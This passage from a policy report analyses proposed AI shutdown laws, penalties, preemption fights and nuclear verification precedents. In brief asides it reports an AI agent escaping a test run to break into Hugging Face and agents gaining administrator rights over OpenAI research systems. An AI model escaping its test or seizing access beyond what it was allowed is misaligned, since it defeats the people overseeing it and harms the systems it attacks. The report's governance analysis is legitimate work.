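Developers often sell access to a model through other companies' clouds as well as their own, so a full shutdown may require several companies to act. Under the draft, a firm that runs a system built on the model can receive an order only if it meets the same revenue test as a developer. If a host falls below that threshold, the developer would have to cut off its access under their contract.

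One of the milder steps in the draft is to switch services that depend on the model to an earlier version. But if the earlier version went through much of the same training, it may have the same fault, and officials would have to decide within hours whether to trust it.

Investigators need the preserved weights to find out what went wrong, but keeping them also creates a risk that someone could steal or restart the copy. The order would not apply to a thief, who would not have a hosted service or $500 million in revenue, and a thief would ignore it even if it did. The government would have to find and seize the hardware, possibly in another country.

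Nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. The developer can delete its own copy and ask download sites to remove theirs, which makes the model harder for new users to find but doesn't affect existing copies. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9% of them delete it when asked, ten copies remain, and any of them can be used to make more. An automated search for the original file would miss many copies, because users routinely compress a model or train it further, which changes the numbers in the file.

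The government has more leverage over very large models, which need expensive chips to run at any useful speed. It could order cloud companies not to host a named model, and most of them would probably comply. Fewer people would then use the model, but a foreign data centre or a well-funded criminal group could still run it. A restriction on an open-weight model therefore has to take effect before release.

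### Penalties and revenue

The penalties in current laws and bills range from a fine that a frontier developer would hardly notice to the end of the company.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Compared with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill), most breaches | $2 million a day | 1% of each day's revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill), defying an emergency order | $20 million a day | 11% of each day's revenue |
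| AI Act (EU law) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, plus withdrawal of the model from the market | 11 days' revenue, if revenue is steady |
| SB 53 (California law) | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes' revenue |
| RAISE Act (New York law) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes', then 23 minutes' revenue |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Dissolution of the company and up to 20 years in prison | Not comparable |

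A penalty of 11% of a company's revenue can exceed the profit from defying a shutdown order, because the company has costs and the order may cover only one of its models. Suppose the order covers a model that brings in half of Anthropic's revenue, or $92 million a day, and running it uses up 60% of that. The company would keep $37 million a day by defying the order and pay at most $20 million a day in penalties. If running costs stayed at 60%, defiance would become unprofitable once the model brought in less than $50 million a day, which is 27% of the company's revenue.

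The penalty looks much heavier when compared with profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, and a penalty of $20 million a day for the quarter's 92 days would have added $1.84 billion, more than quadrupling the loss. But the penalty looks small again next to the value of winning the race. If a head start is worth $20 billion, as in the earlier example of a 1% gain for a $2 trillion company, a developer could defy an order for 1,000 days before the penalties equaled that gain.

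The EU's fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue for a company whose revenue is steady. But the fine is based on the previous financial year, and Anthropic's revenue is growing fast. The company earned $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If all of 2025 had run at that rate, the fine would be $168 million, which is less than one day's revenue by the following summer. A fast-growing developer therefore has an extra reason to break the rule now and pay the fine later.

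Losing the European market is the greater threat to such a company. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, withdrawing all its models would cost it about $37 million in sales a day, almost twice the American bill's highest daily penalty. Withdrawal also takes the dangerous model off the market, which a fine does not.

Dissolution and prison would deter managers who regard a fine as the shareholders' problem. But prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and officials may not want to dissolve a company whose models much of the economy uses. Severe penalties also give people more reason to hide a breach. Fewer people will write internal memos about one if a single memo could send an executive to prison.

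### Injunctions and California's lawsuit

A company that calculates it can afford the fines could still face a court order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could ask the Attorney General to sue over a violation that has happened or is about to happen, and a judge could then order the company to comply. If the company disobeyed, the judge could hold it in contempt of court and keep raising the fines or jail the people responsible.

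States can also sue under existing law. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Suing this way avoids the question of whether an escape from a test counts as a reportable incident. The state's best evidence may be that OpenAI let the run continue after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

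The suit came four months after the attack, and such cases often take years. It could still influence other developers well before a verdict, because a lawsuit gives the state access to internal documents, and if the developer lost, insurers and investors would see how much an escape can cost. A lawsuit is much less useful for stopping a model that is misbehaving now.

### The export order of June 2026

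The US government has already made a developer switch off two frontier models without a shutdown law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the department used national security export controls. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone that evening.

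Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust.

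The government lifted the controls on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for and fixing security risks. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the order was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that none was required to.

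The order took effect within hours, as an emergency power should. But its legal basis was foreigners' access, and it stopped American users only because Anthropic's software lacked controls to check users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider whether they need such controls. A developer that has them could obey the next order of this kind and keep its model running for Americans, or for a research team made up of US citizens.

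Lieu said in a statement reported by the BBC that the department had "awkwardly" invoked an export law, and he offers his bill as the proper tool. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) regards the episode as further evidence that the country needs a more stable system of regulation. Despite their different interests, all three would prefer a written procedure to another unexpected letter.

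### Authority from Congress

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and the Supreme Court has recently enforced this limit more strictly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

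Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that no US agency has the power to restrict frontier AI in general. They work for two AI safety groups and support such restrictions, so their doubts about existing powers deserve some weight. They think the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to justify an order on AI, is meant to secure supplies for national defence, and that a court may not accept it as a power to keep a product off the market.

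The AI Kill Switch Act would largely solve this problem, because Congress would explicitly grant the shutdown power. The main difficulty would then be speed. The draft gives Homeland Security 90 days to write its rules, but according to Mark and Scher, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a major proposed rule, public comment normally takes another 30 to 60, and a final review can take 90 more. Together, these steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time officials need to write the rule or answer comments.

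Collecting information from ten or more companies can require a separate approval. Mark and Scher list steps for this that take 208 days, followed by a final review of up to 60 days. Congress can waive all of these procedures, and a short statutory deadline may imply a waiver of the budget office's review. The draft contains no express waiver, so a company could ask a court to strike down rules the department rushed out to meet the deadline.

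### Free speech

Developers may argue that a model is a form of speech, which the US First Amendment protects. US courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before anyone has heard it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether these protections apply to AI models.

Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect training algorithms as speech, because engineers write them and use them to explain ideas to one another, but probably not weights, which are instructions to a machine. The closest case is *Bernstein*, from the 1990s, in which a researcher challenged export rules on an encryption program he had written. The courts protected the source code that people read, but the case ended without a Supreme Court ruling.

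If this is right, the law is most favourable to restrictions on releasing weights, which are also the ones that have to come early to do any good. A licence requirement could still count as a prior restraint. Mark and Scher say that it would then need clear standards, a quick decision and access to a court, and that the government would have to bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

Although a shutdown order differs from a licence, a court might look for the same protections in both. The AI Kill Switch Act provides court review and an answer within five days of a petition. It doesn't specify who has the burden of proof, and its standards are loose, since a "loss-of-control scenario" can include almost any unintended goal. Users may have a stronger claim than the developer. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that people produce with a model as the users' own speech.

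Courts are also more tolerant of a restriction when the government's reason for it has nothing to do with what the speech says. That would cover an order to stop agents that are breaking into servers, but not an order to stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon. Shutdown evasion is conduct, so a rule against it should be among the easier AI rules to defend.

### Due process

The Constitution also bars the government from taking property without a fair procedure, and under the AI Kill Switch Act a company must obey a shutdown order before it can contest it. The Supreme Court has accepted this sequence in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors halt dangerous mining before any hearing. Like the AI bill, that law gave officials five days to answer a request for relief. But the AI bill also lets them deny the request by not answering,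 which a court may find harder to accept.

The fines are less of a problem because Homeland Security must give notice and the chance of a hearing before imposing one. It must also consider whether the company acted in good faith and disclosed the violation voluntarily.

A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the court that would review shutdown orders, ruled against Anthropic's challenge to a Pentagon blacklisting, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling instead of considering the threats Congress had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If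 judges interpret such laws by dictionary definitions, the bill's broad wording would give officials more power than its sponsors may intend.

### Restrictions on research

Some proposals would restrict dangerous research as well as dangerous models. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about the manufacture and use of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, without an official having to classify it. Congress added information about their design in 1954. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the rule covers private and academic work.

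The government tested the rule in court in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked the article, which American courts almost never do. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the law.

A similar order would be harder to obtain against AI research. To block publication, the government has to show that publishing would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. Mark and Scher point out that judges knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, while no AI system had yet caused destruction on a comparable scale. The events of 2026 have given the government better evidence of loss of control, but a break-in at a software platform still falls far short of that standard. AI research is also harder to contain than hydrogen bomb research, because someone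 who learns of a better training method may be able to use it on rented computers.

The US government has so far preferred to ask companies to pause research rather than order them to. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The NSA also asked them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models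 from helping anyone develop new attacks.

A request avoids the constitutional problem because the companies can refuse it, and these two appear to have accepted part of it. But a request cannot stop a laboratory that wants to publish or sell what it finds. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposes slowing the research at all. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

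### Criticism of kill-switch laws

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would turn off, and when using it would be justified. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) dismisses the idea as a response to science fiction, such as an AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out its controllers. That example weakens the dismissal, because agents had gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research systems that same month.

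Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security issues the shutdown order and the company carries it out, so the government doesn't hold a remote switch that a hacker could steal. The draft doesn't define "shut down", which could mean closing the public service, stopping every internal copy, or also ending the tasks that agents have started on other people's computers. CISA could fix this by requiring each company to keep a list of where its models run and to practise stopping all of them.

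A shutdown is worthwhile if *qH* > *C*, where *q* is the chance that it prevents a harm of size *H*, and *C* is the cost of the shutdown itself. If *C* is one day of Anthropic's revenue, or $185 million, a 2% chance of preventing $10 billion in damage is enough. But $100 million in damage, the threshold at which the bill counts unintended conduct as an incident, would not justify a full day's shutdown even if the shutdown were certain to prevent it. Customers' losses would raise *C*, while deaths and harms that could spread would raise *H*. The bill's requirement of a proportionate response is therefore important, and officials would need to have worked out the milder options in advance.

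The best reply to Klaassen and Frazier is that the government will act in an emergency whether or not Congress has written a procedure. In June, one department acted alone under an export law and gave Anthropic no details of its security concern. The bill would require a finding, consultation with two other officials, a report to Congress and access to a court. An administration could still use the power to punish a company it disliked, because the company must obey before any judge sees the evidence. Congress could reduce that danger by making the order lapse after a few days unless a judge confirms it.

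## Whether rules pass, and how jurisdictions undercut one another

Congress has to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before anyone can use its emergency powers. Governments also worry that strict rules will send AI companies elsewhere. If one government weakens its rules to keep jobs and data centres, its neighbours may do the same, which economists call a race to the bottom. But when a market is too valuable to leave, companies obey its rules and sometimes apply them worldwide, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect.

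### When a developer leaves and when it complies

Suppose that complying with a rule costs a developer *K* a year. If the rule covers anyone who builds AI models in a territory, the developer gains by moving away when *K* is greater than the yearly cost of the move, *M*. If the rule covers anyone who *sells* there, moving doesn't help. The developer would have to give up its customers there, which makes sense only if *K* is greater than the yearly profit they bring in, *V*.

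In the earlier example, a developer earned $37 million a day in the EU. If it keeps 40% of that after running costs, *V* is about $5.4 billion a year. An off switch would cost far less than *V*. A rule that let the developer sell in the EU only if it held a model back worldwide could cost more, and the developer might then leave.

A developer that follows a rule in one market will follow it in others if keeping two versions of its product costs more than applying the rule everywhere. Requirements for training or for off switches therefore tend to spread, because a developer trains a model once and can use the same switch everywhere. A ban on release spreads less easily, since the developer can block users in one country and sell in another. The country with the ban also stays exposed, because an agent that escapes in another country can still attack servers in the country that banned it.

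| | What helps developers escape a rule | What helps the rule spread |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | New ones can go wherever power and permits are easiest to get | Finished ones can't move |
| Staff | A few senior researchers can start a laboratory abroad | Large teams are slow to relocate |
| Customers | Developers can serve them from abroad | A rule tied to sales applies wherever the developer is based |
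| Chips | Developers can rent them in other countries | The United States controls exports of the most advanced ones |

The United States has the strongest position because it controls chip exports and has many of the customers and researchers. A small country that wanted to attract developers by offering weak rules would need either American permission to import the best chips or a Chinese supplier. A single US state has much less leverage over data centres, because developers can build them in the state next door, but a large state like California can still require companies to follow its rules if they want to sell there.

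### What developers have done

Developers have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. Earlier that spring, Italy's data protection authority had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The company switched off ChatGPT there, made changes, and restored it about four weeks later. Italy's order also changed the company's practice across Europe, though not worldwide, because the changes included a form that let anyone in Europe object to the use of their data for training.

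Companies withhold products from a jurisdiction more often than they leave it. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU almost four months after its American release. In 2024 Meta decided not to offer Europeans its new open-weight models that could interpret images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Both cases were mainly about personal data, so they are only indirect evidence of how companies would react to a shutdown rule. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still headquartered in California, despite its law on frontier models.

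Warnings that companies will leave a jurisdiction can help defeat a rule even if none of them leave. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so leaving would not exempt anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main stated reason was that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, but he also stressed that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, has no shutdown requirement.

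New York then followed California. Its legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. California's rule spread, as the Brussels effect would predict, but it weakened New York's law.

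The states' rules have also influenced a federal proposal. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that parts of the June draft borrow heavily from the California and New York laws and from a similar one in Illinois. A state that acts early can therefore influence national law, unless Congress overrides it first.

### The European delay

The EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and later still for AI built into some regulated products. These rules include the EU's clearest off-switch requirement, which is that a person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it with a stop button or something similar.

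Competitive pressure is one possible explanation. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed a delay in a package meant to make European business more competitive.

The official explanation for the delay is that companies had no technical standards for complying with the rules. Europe's standards bodies did miss their 2025 deadline, and the Commission's original proposal would have let the rules start earlier if the standards were ready.

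The two explanations predict different outcomes for the rules on general-purpose models. The companies had also asked for a pause in these rules, which apply to the world's richest developers. If pressure alone had decided the matter, the EU should have postponed them as well. Instead, the European Commission began enforcing them on schedule in August 2026, when developers already had the Code of Practice to follow.

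Missing standards therefore better explain which rules the EU postponed. They don't fully explain why it postponed them at all, because it could have enforced the Act's general wording and let companies work out how to comply. Parliament and the member states also preferred a fixed date to one that depended on the standards, which suggests that they valued certainty for business over an early start. The shortage of standards is also partly connected to industry's wishes, since companies' own experts do much of the drafting, though there is no good evidence that they delayed it on purpose.

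### Washington against the states

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Opponents of state AI rules have sought preemption from Congress since 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such rules from a budget bill. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* attributes the ban's failure to opposition among Republicans.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to sue states with "onerous" AI laws and to limit their access to some federal money, including from a programme to build broadband networks, according to Mollenkamp's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*. The order can't repeal a state law, so government lawyers have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. States could also challenge the order,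 as Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides* (2026) notes. The threat to withhold money may still discourage a poorer state from acting, much as a company's threat to leave would, but it did not stop New York from enacting the RAISE Act that December.

The White House's later legislative framework makes a better argument for preemption. It describes AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A model trained in one state and sold in all fifty could face fifty sets of audits, and no single state can judge the effect on relations with China. The framework would still let states enforce general laws that protect children.

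But states can act when Congress doesn't. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that on 16 June 2026 more than 200 state legislators, 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to drop preemption from a federal plan. They warned that preemption would limit their ability to act while AI was advancing quickly.

### The FRONTIER Act, from ceiling to floor

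The legislators objected to a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have preempted state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Democrats would get binding federal rules, and companies would no longer face new ones from the states. The Institute for Law & AI writes that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support preemption, and that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade Trahan.

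In July the two introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. Such a bill sets a federal ceiling that states can't exceed, whereas a federal floor would let them demand more.

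A ceiling would be particularly risky in this bill because officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models below the threshold, federal officials couldn't regulate them, and a court might hold that the states couldn't either.

The bill would keep states involved in enforcement by letting a state attorney general opt in to receive reports and sue for penalties. Suppose the US Justice Department would pursue a given breach 40% of the time and a state would do so 30% of the time, independently. At least one would then act 1 − (0.6 × 0.7), or 58%, of the time. If every case succeeded, deterring the breach would require a penalty of 2.5 times the gain with the Justice Department alone, but only about 1.7 times with both. A single national rule can therefore have many enforcers, which answers part of the states' complaint.

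On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated bill that would preempt state laws weaker than the federal rule and keep more protective ones, "to create a federal floor". A week later, Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill's text had not yet been released. The change improves the bill's chances among Democrats but gives up much of what Congressman Jay Obernolte had wanted. His July announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, promoted the bill partly as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Companies also have less reason to support a floor than a uniform standard, because they would still face any stricter state laws on top of the federal rule.

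### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's contents and the reaction. The bill sets the same threshold of harm as the FRONTIER Act and differs mainly in who decides.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
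|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks and proves its case |
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Register with the Commerce Department but need no licence |
| Other federal agencies | Can't restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe | Can't suspend a model |
| State laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Preempts them | Preempts some of them |

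Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless officials made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Defying it would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, half the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum. If Congress passed both bills, they could conflict. The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security shut down a model after an incident, while the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department's orders the only federal way to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

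Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft as the weaker of the two. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft lets a developer pay its evaluator as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. But an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

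Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today, and could forestall stronger laws later. The export order of June 2026 supports the first point. The Commerce Department stopped two of Anthropic's models within hours, but under the bill it would first have to convince a judge. A ruling could still come quickly, because federal courts can issue temporary orders the same day. Proving that a model is about to cause a disaster would be harder, especially if the best evidence is the developer's own test results.

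Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices that had asked to see it. He said it left out some things the company wanted, partly because ideas such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing were too new. The company also told lawmakers that it would rewrite the wording on preemption, which it called "not precise enough". Mowshowitz (2026) was unconvinced. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he argues that a company that circulates a bill shows what it will settle for, and that these terms were poor even as a compromise.

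Anthropic may have judged correctly what the Senate would accept. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had asked for a role for "independent judges" when he blocked a stricter bill in September. But the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, so the company also had an obvious interest in making the next such order harder to issue.

### One senator's objection

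Cruz blocked that bill on 29 September, the day the White House Accord was signed. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz objected. Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) gives the same account, citing Warner's office, and names the bill as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026.

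The bill would have created an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department that could set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that federal standards must also deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the same day that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

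One senator can easily stop a bill that skips the normal process, so we can't infer from the objection how a vote would have gone. Josh Hawley, another Republican, had called for mandatory testing before release in a newspaper article that day. The Senate also blocked a Republican bill in September, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to make sure people could shut down their AI systems. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, describes the bill as one of several unsuccessful attempts.

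### The AI Kill Switch Act and the next Congress

Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in the lame-duck session, between November's election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January 2027. The bill is still in committee. If it doesn't pass by then, it expires and he will have to introduce it again.

Lieu will then be in a much better position to promote it, because Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November and House Democrats elected him caucus chair, the fourth-highest post in their leadership. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reports that he also plans to release a bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. It would set a federal floor, as HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law, does for medical records. Lieu wants Congress to set broad standards and leave the details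 to agencies, because specific requirements could go out of date. This would avoid fixing a compute threshold in law, but it would give companies more chances to challenge an agency's authority in court.

A Democratic majority can hold hearings and pass bills in the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so some Republicans would have to agree. Trump would then have to sign the bill. Before the election, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. When reporters asked him in September why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

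Bills with Republican sponsors have the best chance of passing, since Trump's threat was aimed at Democratic legislation. The AI Kill Switch Act has a Republican sponsor, Nathaniel Moran. So does the Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer. It would have the government's standards agency publish guidelines for tracking AI agents and revoking their access. Common Dreams points out that the guidelines would be voluntary, so the bill would be easier to pass but would not restrain a developer that wanted to cheat. At the other extreme, Sanders and Casar propose banning superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban and says it is unclear how much support it has.

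### Polls and money

Voters say they want AI rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for such rules, told Newsweek that 81% of voters in its own pre-election poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. Few people would tell a pollster that they oppose safety, so the figure means little by itself. Gallup asked a better question in 2025 because it mentioned a drawback, and 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Neither poll measured how many people would change their vote over the issue.

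Companies can concentrate their money on the few races and lawmakers that matter most. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards. These sums are small for the industry. If a law would cost a $2 trillion company even 0.1% of its value, the company could spend up to $2 billion to stop it without losing money overall.

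### The case against restriction

Opponents of strict rules have a serious argument that delaying AI could lead to many preventable deaths. Dario Amodei, who himself wants some restrictions, wrote in 2024 that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If better medicine from AI would prevent only 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. Slower economic growth would add to the harm, and people in poor countries might suffer most.

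Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the disaster it might prevent. If the danger is an accident that kills a million people, a year's delay would have to cut its probability by 60 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it caused. If the danger is the death of all 8 billion people, a cut of 0.0075 percentage points would be enough. People who disagree about restricting AI often disagree about which of these dangers to worry about. The argument is strong against a long moratorium but very weak against the AI Kill Switch Act, since an off switch delays medical research only when someone uses it.

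Restrictions may also concentrate power. A large company can afford lawyers and auditors that a new competitor can't. Cruz has made this case for years. IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control* quotes him warning of "heavy compliance costs" for startups and calling government guidance documents "something out of Orwell". The FRONTIER Act partly addresses his objection by requiring licensed assessors only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, but it doesn't address the concern about state power. A government that can switch off any model can use that power against companies it dislikes, and if it also bans open-weight models, citizens can use only the AI systems that a few companies and officials allow.

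Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, doubts that kill switches address a real problem. He told NBC News that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" and become impossible to shut down, and he would prefer mandatory monitoring. Nobody has reported a model that its developer could not eventually stop, but the claim that AI systems do not grab computers is harder to defend after July's break-in. Monitoring is also of limited use unless someone can act on an alarm.

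The argument about China has the most influence in Washington. Cruz describes AI as an economic and ideological race. If American developers stop while Chinese ones continue, the most powerful systems may end up under a government with less regard for individual freedom. How much of any American lead a rule would use up depends on its design. If the United States is six months ahead, a 45-day review like the one in Warner's bill uses up a quarter of that lead. But developers can train the next model during the review, so each model comes out 45 days late and the delay doesn't accumulate. An open-ended pause like the one Sanders and Casar propose could use up the whole lead. The argument also depends on Chinese developers facing lighter rules, although China required incident reports before any American state did.

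## What nuclear safeguards and arms control achieved

A rule that slowed American AI developers would reduce any lead they have over China by less if China followed a matching rule, but each government would want proof that the other was complying. States have tried this kind of checking, called verification, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for more than half a century, with very uneven results.

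### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because getting enough weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

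1. The state declares its nuclear facilities, including their layout, and the amount of material in each. Mines, mills and some waste sites are exempt.
2. Plant operators keep accounts of all the material that enters, leaves or stays in each part of a plant.
3. The IAEA puts tamper-evident seals on containers and installs its own cameras. If a seal is intact and nobody has touched the container, the last count still holds.
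4. Inspectors compare the accounts with what is actually there. They count and weigh items, measure radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis.
5. If the figures don't match, the agency asks the state for an explanation, measures again or requests wider access.
6. If doubts remain, the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries, can refer the state to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose binding sanctions.

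The IAEA can refer a state if it cannot confirm that the state's nuclear activities are peaceful, without having to prove that the state is building a bomb. Most of the AI laws described earlier leave the burden of proof with the regulator. In practice, though, Baker finds that the IAEA refers a state only when it has fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

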